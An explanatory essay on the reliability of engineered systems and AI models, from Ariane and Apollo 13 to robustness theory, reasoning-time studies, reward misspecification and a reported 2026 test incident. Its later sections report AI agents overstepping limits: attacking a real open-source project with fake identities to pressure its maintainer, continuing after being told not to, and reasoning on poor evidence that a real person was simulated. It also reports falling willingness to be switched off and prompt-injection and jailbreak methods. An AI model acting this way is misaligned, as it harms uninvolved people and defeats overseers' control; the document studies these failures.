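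A weird machine may surprise its designer and still be predictable to an attacker. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory* describes attacks that make systems act against their builders' intent "repeatedly and reliably". The predictability of a machine's actions therefore depends partly on who has studied the machine, and an attacker may have studied its unintended behaviour more closely than its builders have.

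Dullien's advice on defences differs from the Ariane recommendations because stopping is more dangerous for a rocket in flight than for a program that guards passwords. Dullien prefers defences that detect weird states and stop the program quickly. A program that guards passwords can usually shut down without hurting anyone, and every further input it accepts may help an attacker. The Ariane investigators wanted the reference units to keep sending data whatever happened. A rocket needs guidance at every moment of its flight, and even a rough estimate of its direction would have been better than diagnostic data.

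### The lander that became a lifeboat

Unplanned use of spare equipment can also save lives. In April 1970, nearly 56 hours into Apollo 13's flight to the Moon, one of the two oxygen tanks failed and damaged the supply from the other. Without oxygen, the main spacecraft's fuel cells could not generate electricity. EBSCO's *Apollo 13 Crew Survives Onboard Explosion* explains that the command module, the part that would return to Earth, had only about ten hours of battery power, which the crew needed for re-entry. The three astronauts moved into the lunar module, in which two of them were supposed to land on the Moon. It provided power and life support until shortly before re-entry.

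The lander was built to support two people for two days, but it had to support three for four days. The crew cut their energy use to a fifth of normal and had 20 per cent of the lander's electrical power left at the end, according to a first-hand account in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. At the normal rate, the journey would have needed about four times the energy the batteries held. The command module's square canisters for removing carbon dioxide did not fit the lander's round openings, so the crew had to make an adapter.

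An unplanned use of equipment also did great harm to the same mission. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* traces the oxygen tank's failure to work on the ground two weeks before launch. The tank would not empty in the usual way, so engineers boiled off the oxygen by running its internal heaters for about eight hours. Nobody had used this procedure before or tested the tank for it. Safety switches were supposed to cut the current if the heaters became too hot, but they were rated for 30 volts and the ground supply delivered 65. When the switches began to open, the current welded them shut. Parts of the heater assembly probably reached about 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit (540 °C), which severely damaged the insulation on nearby wires. In flight, those wires short-circuited and started a fire in the tank.

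| Unplanned use | What started it | Time to notice and act | What people could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane's alignment function | A timer setting from Ariane 4 | 2.3 seconds from first shutdown to break-up | Nothing in time |
| Knight's Power Peg | A reused flag | 45 minutes, after 89 minutes of e-mails | A growing position, but not its source |
| Apollo's tank heaters | Engineers emptying the tank | Two weeks until launch | Temperature readings whose meaning they missed |
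| Apollo's lander | The crew and Mission Control | About four days | How much power and other supplies remained |

Time clearly mattered. The article *Normal Accidents* notes that, on Perrow's account, interacting failures do not make a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical. Apollo's controllers used their time well. In the flight transcript on Spacelog, Mission Control tells the crew that a backup team is already in the simulators, testing engine firings and ways to align the spacecraft by the stars. Other controllers took three days to write a plan for restarting the command module, a job that NASA says would normally have taken three months.

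The lander also had its own batteries, oxygen and engine, and a different company had built it, so it was independent of the failed equipment and the burst tank did not disable it. Ariane's backup, by contrast, was an exact copy of the unit it was supposed to replace. The Apollo crew also risked little by using the lander, because the main spacecraft was already failing. When the Ariane function failed, it brought down a rocket with no other serious fault.

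Using the lander as a lifeboat was only partly improvised. According to EBSCO's account, a training simulation not long before the flight had produced a lifeboat procedure, and both the crew and Mission Control thought of the idea early, though they still had to adapt the procedure.

People also chose to run the tank heaters, so human judgement alone does not explain the difference. They consulted colleagues and stayed within the written limits for voltage and current. But they assumed that the safety switches would protect the tank, and nobody checked that the switches were working. An ammeter on the control panel would have shown that the heaters were still drawing current when the switches should have cut it off. The Apollo 13 Review Board concluded that NASA would have replaced the tank if anyone had known how long the heaters had run with failed switches.

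## Are larger AI models, and models given more time to reason, more dependable?

Spare capacity in an AI model is much harder to locate than an unused function in a program, which an engineer can find in the code and switch off. Large models often have far more *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, than they need to fit their training examples. Many models can also spend longer on a question by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Both kinds of surplus usually raise average scores. A dependable model must also handle unusual inputs and perform consistently over repeated attempts, and the evidence that surplus capacity helps with these is mixed.

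### Why a smooth fit needs spare parameters

Solving *n* equations generally takes *n* unknowns, so a model with about *n* parameters can usually fit *n* training examples. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting them smoothly takes many more parameters. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If this constant is high, a tiny change to a photograph may change the model's answer.

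Suppose each of the *n* examples consists of *d* numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the labels contain some random error. A model that fits the examples more closely than the true pattern does must have memorised some of that error. Bubeck and Sellke show that if such a model has *p* parameters then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

sensitivity ≥ √(*nd*/*p*)

With 60,000 examples of 100 numbers each, *nd* is 6 million. A model with 60,000 parameters then has a sensitivity of at least 10. Increasing the parameters a hundredfold, to 6 million, lowers that minimum to 1. Adding many more brings little benefit, because a model that gives opposite labels to examples about one unit apart needs a sensitivity of roughly 1 whatever its size.

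The proof starts with a single function, fixed before anyone sees the data. The proof assumes *isoperimetry*, a common property in high dimensions, which means that a smooth function takes values close to its average on nearly all inputs. A smooth function can therefore hardly output +1 for half the examples and −1 for the rest. If the labels are random, its chance of fitting them all is at most about *e* to the power −*nd*/*L*², where *L* is its sensitivity. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e* to the power *p* distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is tiny unless *p* is at least *nd*/*L*². Rearranging this gives the law.

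About *nd* parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke put a smooth bump around each training example, whose height is that example's label. Each bump needs *d* parameters for its position and one for its height, so the total is *n*(*d* + 1). The resulting function is smooth and fits every example, but it would be useless in practice because its output is zero for any input far from all the training examples. In high dimensions, that includes nearly every new input.

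### What the robustness law leaves open

The law gives a minimum sensitivity, and a model with many parameters can still be far above it. It concerns the fit to training examples, so it does not guarantee good answers to new questions. It also applies only to models that fit some of the random error. Bubeck and Sellke note that engineers might not need a large model if they stop training before the model begins to fit this error, and that an experiment had already supported this idea.

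Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in which researchers had trained networks to resist small deliberate changes to the images. Accuracy on altered images jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million. The law suggests that 1 million to 10 million parameters are needed, depending on how many dimensions the images vary in. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, it suggests 10 billion to 100 billion, whereas networks trained for robustness at the time had at most about 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

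Later theorists found that the result depends on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers data with any distribution within a bounded region. In that case, according to Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026), the factor *d* disappears from the bound. Peter shows that the original bound still holds when extreme values are more common than isoperimetry allows, but only if the model is not too large for its data. For larger models, the guaranteed minimum falls roughly in proportion to 1/*p* instead of 1/√*p*. Peter also cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues of two simplified kinds of network. One met the law once it had about *nd* parameters, but the other, in which training adjusts only the last layer, stayed fragile at any size.

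Experiments with real models also suggest that size alone does little for robustness. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues quote a 2024 study by Howe and colleagues that found larger language models "modestly more robust on most tasks, though the effect is not reliable". Size helps more when training includes attacks. In another study they cite, researchers trained an image model with about a billion parameters on some 5 billion examples, using deliberate alterations. It correctly classified 71 per cent of altered ImageNet pictures, at least 10 percentage points more than earlier models, and 84 per cent of unaltered ones. The model was a tenth of the smallest size that Bubeck and Sellke suggested, but it still misclassified 29 per cent of altered pictures, so it was hardly robust.

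### Equal scores, different behaviour

Spare parameters also give a model more than one way to fit the same data, just as six rotors give a drone more than one way to hover. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test, which uses examples from the same source as the training data.

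A model could recognise cows by adding up two clues, with weight *a* on the animal's shape and weight 1 − *a* on the presence of grass, and answering "cow" when the total is above 0.5. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every other animal stands on sand, any value of *a* gives a perfect score. But a cow on a beach scores only *a*, so a version with *a* = 0.8 recognises it and one with *a* = 0.3 does not. Which version the engineers get may depend on the random numbers that training started from.

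D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and confirmed that the models scored about equally on the ordinary test. They then gave the models *stress tests*, which changed the conditions or focused on particular groups of cases. The models' results on these tests diverged in every application.

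If changed conditions had only made the task harder, all the models would have got worse by similar amounts. The training data were not necessarily misleading either. Misleading data cause a different kind of failure, as when a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so every well-fitted model would tend to use them. With underspecification, a model that relies on the right clues can score just as well as one that does not, but nothing in the process selects the model with the right clues. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the required behaviour, and suggest that engineers may be able to enforce it without lowering the ordinary score.

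Differences between models have become less of a concern among the most capable ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the errors of larger and more capable models have become very similar, which makes voting between them less effective for the reasons given earlier. Most users now also share a few models that others have trained, so they never see the versions that training from a different random start would have produced. They still see one model answer the same question differently on different days.

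### More time to reason, against an attacker

Engineers can give a model more time to reason after training. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes a model harder to manipulate. They used two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied both the computation the model spent on reasoning and the attacker's resources. They did not train the models to resist the attacks.

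In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One method filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a program that tried up to 25 attacks and learned from each failure. The attacks succeeded more often with more examples or attempts, but for a fixed number of either, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. When the researchers hid instructions in a web page, extra reasoning also reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in most settings.

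A little extra reasoning sometimes made an attack more successful. If an attacker tells a model to multiply its answer by seven, a model that has barely begun to reason may be unable to do so even if it tries. With somewhat more computation it can do the multiplication, and with much more it ignores the instruction.

Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were vague. It can help a model apply a rule, but it cannot settle what the rule should be. In another test, the attacking program tried to extract information about harmful activities and succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. It often did so by removing any sign of bad intent, for example by turning a question about how to hide a plan into a general question about online privacy. The researchers point out that a helpful answer to the new question may not break any rule.

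Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, which the researchers then tried at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

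The highest level took about twice as many attempts to defeat as the lowest. This is a useful improvement, but the highest level is still far from secure. Each level had 80 trials, and in the bottom row the top three levels differ by only one or two successful prompts.

An attacker can also try to take away the reserve by persuading a model to reason only briefly before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues describe this "Think Less" attack, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could look for unusually short reasoning, so this attack is easier to notice than most.

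Later researchers found that the benefit depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason longer. But when the attacker could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This could happen because each extra step is another chance to reveal something the model should not. If that chance is 0.1 per cent per step, it rises to about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size do not explain this. Extra reasoning seems to strengthen defences the model already has from training, so it is a poor substitute for that training.

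### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning can be harmful even without an attacker. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to find cases where more reasoning lowers accuracy, and tested nine models on them. In one set-up, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let each model choose how much to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

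The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a question that also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Models often reached the correct answer partway through their reasoning but then returned to the irrelevant details. The table also includes a test of models' stated willingness to be switched off.

| Measure | Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
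|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counts, with irrelevant probabilities | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Correct counts, with five irrelevant probabilities | DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 30% |
| Correct counts, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Willing to be switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| Willing to be switched off | OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |

In another task, models predicted 500 students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades poorly. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers included a few examples of other students with their grades. A model with more time can come up with more explanations, and without real data to check them against,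 it may choose a worse one.

DeepSeek R1 had the steepest fall in accuracy in the table, but only when the model chose how long to reason. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, its accuracy on this task hardly changed. The model may have reasoned longer on attempts that were already going wrong, in which case the extra reasoning didn't cause the errors. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both set-ups, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself reduced accuracy.

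Gema and colleagues built their tasks to expose failures, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. Results on questions about being switched off also differed between models, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. Still, Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed enough that anyone testing it only with short reasoning would have poorly predicted its answers after longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model at every length of reasoning it will use.

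### Steady errors and scattered errors

Two systems can be equally inaccurate while one is much easier to predict. Suppose the right answer is 100. One system always gives 110, and the other gives 90 or 110 at random. Each has an average squared error of 100. All of the first system's error is *bias*, the same mistake every time, so an engineer can correct it by subtracting 10. All of the second system's error is *variance*, or scatter around its own average, and no fixed correction removes it. In general,

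error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. They measured it by asking models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions and fixing real software.

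Errors were more scattered on questions that needed more reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors were much more scattered in the longer half. Asking the models for more reasoning, however, raised accuracy and made errors slightly less scattered in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt is therefore a sign of unpredictable errors, even though a larger reasoning budget may be a good idea.

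Size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, especially on hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. They found a clearer trend when they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (scattered error), which suggests that the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

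Incoherence can rise even when a model's answers become less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, while a larger one has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 12. The larger model's incoherence is 60 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the smaller one, yet its answers vary less and its total error is four-fifths lower.

Averaging several answers reduces their scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and compared groups of different sizes. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a single answer has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 60, averaging four answers reduces the total error from 100 to 55, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 42. No number of answers can bring it below 40. This limit also applied to voting between programs that share a mistake. A robot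 or software agent also cannot average actions it cannot undo.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers and training goals that they believe matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that a badly chosen training goal would add a bias that greater capability does not remove, and that this bias could become the main source of error.

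### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models' errors with people's judgements of how hard the questions were. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), their test covers five areas, including simple arithmetic, anagrams and geography, and 189 people in the United States and Britain took part.

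According to a researcher's summary of the findings, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, larger and more extensively trained models did better on hard tasks but became less reliable on simple ones, and they gave plausible wrong answers where they might have declined to answer. The drop in reliability on simple tasks contradicts people's expectation that a system that answers hard questions will get easy ones right. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert argues that human checking is not the solution, because people trust the models too much and miss errors at every level of difficulty. The researchers later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

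Those models are now old, and the best current ones make far fewer elementary mistakes. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on each of four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers.

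The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt, but under the strict rule they passed an average of only 85.8 per cent of the families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best of them, which passed 92.4 per cent, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five passed every family under a looser rule that allowed for failed attempts, so they could do the tasks but did not always succeed. The looser rule barely separated twelve representative models, which scored between 98.5 and 100 per cent, but their scores under the strict rule ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent.

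An average of 85.8 per cent is better than it looks. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The errors must therefore cluster, and all of them lie in about 14 per cent of the families, where roughly one answer in five is wrong. This makes the failures more predictable. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols.

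The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd.

A model can also be consistently wrong. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 were shown a shelf of law books with gaps for two more. On each of three attempts, all three models answered that two more would not fit.

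### Measuring the steps as well as the result

Most of these studies score only the final answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also compare the steps that agents take. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, using twelve measures of consistency, resistance to disturbances, how well a model's confidence matches its success, and the severity of harm when it breaks a rule. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models from different companies had similar reliability.

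To measure *outcome consistency*, they run each task several times. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, its score on the task is (2*p* − 1)². This equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so it falls as the variance of the outcome rises. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. If an agent's success rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent, its score falls from 0.64 to 0. Reliability may therefore have improved slowly partly because agents now sometimes succeed at tasks they used to fail every time.

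*Trajectory consistency* uses two measures of how predictable an agent's actions are. The first compares how often the agent uses each type of action from run to run, and the second compares the order of its actions. Suppose an agent searches, reads and then writes on one run, and reads, searches and then writes on the next. It uses each action equally often, so it scores 1 on the first measure. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes among three steps, so it scores only 1/3 on the second, even though both runs may end in the same correct file.

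Rabanser and colleagues say this difference matters because a process that changes on every run is harder to audit, and because different steps can fail in different ways. They suggest leaving this measure out for open-ended creative work, where varied steps may be welcome. They also keep safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would still have a good average.

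### Which surplus improved what

The two kinds of surplus have different strengths, and so does the use of several answers.

| Surplus | Average results | Worst-case results | Action predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Usually better, especially on hard questions | Small, unreliable gains unless training includes attacks | No clear gain; errors on the hardest questions may scatter more |
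| A larger reasoning budget | Usually better, but worse on some tasks with distractions | Better against attacks when the rules are clear and the reasoning is hidden | Slightly more consistent answers in most models tested; little evidence about steps |
| Averaging several answers | Better where errors scatter | No protection against a mistake that the answers share | Steadier answers, but unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo |

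The evidence is strongest for the first column and weakest for the last. Final answers are easy to score, but comparing steps requires repeated runs and a record of every action. The evidence on worst cases comes mainly from known attacks, so it may overstate how well a model would resist a new one.

A company that uses a model to sort invoices will probably get fewer mistakes if it chooses a larger model or gives the model more time to reason. But neither change is likely to make the model follow the same procedure every time. A company that also needs this would have to run the same invoices repeatedly, compare the recorded steps, and write the required order of steps into ordinary software around the model.

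## Do more capable AI agents take more actions that nobody foresaw?

Companies often let an AI agent choose how to carry out a task. A more capable agent has more steps to choose from because it can do more with the same tools. Whether it surprises people more often also depends on its goal.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that people cannot foresee in detail what much more intelligent minds will do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later used chess to illustrate the point. If you could always predict a grandmaster's next move, you could play as well as a grandmaster by making the moves you predicted. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all of a much stronger player's moves, but can still predict who will win.

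Predicting who will win a chess game can be much easier than predicting the winner's moves. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, someone rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 per cent of the available points. A spectator who guesses each of the winner's moves correctly half the time has about one chance in a trillion of getting 40 right in a row. Greater ability makes the outcome easier to predict but the actions harder, at least for a weaker observer. An equally strong player would foresee many more of the moves.

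A spectator can forecast that the stronger chess player will win only by knowing that this player wants to win. If somebody has paid the player to lose, the forecast will almost certainly be wrong. Legal chess moves are also harmless to bystanders, but an agent connected to the internet can complete its task and still hurt someone along the way. Even a correct forecast that the agent will succeed therefore does not mean the outcome will be safe.

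### How a flawed goal changes the forecast

Suppose a programmer rewards a chess program only for capturing pieces, because players who capture more pieces usually win. A weak program captures whatever it can and so wins more games. A strong one can capture everything except the king, but it gets no reward for checkmate, so the game may end in a draw.

A simple model shows how a flaw that is harmless in a weak agent can be ruinous in a strong one. An agent compares some number of randomly chosen plans and picks the one with the highest score. Ordinary plans have a true quality from 0 to 10, and their score matches it. But one plan in 1,000 exploits a mistake in the scoring, so it scores 20 even though it is worthless.

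| Plans the agent compares | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

An engineer who tested agents that compare up to 100 plans would notice few problems. The outcome is hardest to predict at about 700 plans, where the agent finds an exploit half the time. At 10,000 plans, the outcome is predictable again, but only to someone who knows about the mistake.

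*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly treats a flawed reward as a weighted mix of true quality and a feature that raises the reward without improving the result. In one of its examples, training on people's preferences lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well.

### Small agents with flawed rewards

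Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this pattern in neural networks that learned by trial and error. They used four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed measures of success, trained agents on each, and also scored the agents on the intended goal. As they made the networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, results on the intended goal fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

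One of the abrupt falls came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway, some of which the agent controlled. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are travelling along the motorway at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 then travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays stopped, the average is 28.6, so the agent earns a higher reward even though the passengers in the waiting car never arrive.

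Other kinds of capacity had similar effects. When the agent could control acceleration more finely, its measured score stayed about the same but it did worse on the intended goal. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both scores and then lowered the one for the intended goal, even though larger networks had caused no such decline with the same flawed measure. More infection testing gave the epidemic agent better information, but it did slightly worse on the intended goal, which included political cost.

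A flawed measure did not always cause harm. In another version of Riverraid, the designers wanted a high game score but rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge it from the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient who could afford the insulin might call it a success.

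Most of the flawed measures would have passed a simple check of whether the measured and intended scores rose and fell together. Of the four cases that Pan and colleagues highlight, only the motorway example had a negative correlation. But these networks learned a single task from scratch and could not read an instruction. A language model has learned a great deal about what people want, so it might recognise that nobody wants cars to wait on a slip road indefinitely.

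### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose maintainer had no part in the test. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

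The conditions were unusually permissive. The institute had connected the agents to the internet, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way when its instructions were correct.

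The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unauthorised actions in their 44 runs. If they had taken them in the same proportion of runs as Mythos 5, the chance of finding none in 44 runs would have been about one in 30,000, assuming that the runs were comparable.

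Some of this was foreseeable. A week before the discovery, UK AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and anyone who knew the goal could have predicted that a persistent agent would keep looking for a way in. But the institute did not anticipate how far an agent would go. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk based on earlier, less capable models.

### Eight models with the same access

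To test whether other models would do the same, the institute then gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each task named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. A simulator without internet access produced the replies to the agent's commands, so no attack could reach a real person. The table shows how often each agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

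| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
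| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Among OpenAI's models, attacks became more common as capability increased, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The rate also rose from Claude Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, but fell almost to zero in later Claude models. Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300 runs. These results are strong evidence that greater capability does not always lead to more attacks.

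The models' reasons for not attacking matter as much as their attack rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome them. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be out of bounds or harmful, and extra skill alone would not remove that reason. Both explanations come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

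Several of the rates are also uncertain. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer runs, so part of the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 may come from the set-up. GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described the replies to its commands as fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs, and it might act differently on the real internet. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

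The study also counts unauthorised actions, some of which may have been foreseen, since the researchers were looking for exactly this kind of attack after July. To measure surprise, they would have had to ask people to predict what each agent would do and compare the predictions with the results.

### Asking an agent what it would do

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's behaviour can be predicted by asking it. They replayed the July attack in a simulator and stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and either let it continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

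With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays. The plain prohibition greatly reduced the attacks, which evidence of harm had not done, but 12 per cent is still a high rate of disobedience.

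Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often continued an attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some would have supported the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect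 that the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task.

They suggest that training may have rewarded such reasoning because it helps to complete tasks. That would be a flawed reward of the kind Pan and colleagues studied, but the evidence for it is indirect. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four separate incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly encourage such reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

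### What the agent can do and what it can reach

An agent's capabilities are different from its *affordances*, the access and tools it has for affecting the world. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also distinguish *permissions*, what the agent is authorised to do with that access. An internet connection is an affordance, and a rule that the agent may use it only to download tools is a permission. Affordances and permissions are outside the model, while its capabilities and its *propensities*, or what it tends to do with those capabilities, are inside it.

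The programmer Simon Willison called the July attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled filters. Internet access was necessary, since an agent without it could not have contacted the maintainer. But the other five models had the same access and took no unauthorised action, so access alone does not explain what Mythos 5 did. The tests differ in which of these factors they changed.

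| Test | Ability | Affordances |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: larger networks, longer training | Varied | Not varied |
| Pan and colleagues: finer control, more infection testing | Not varied | Varied |
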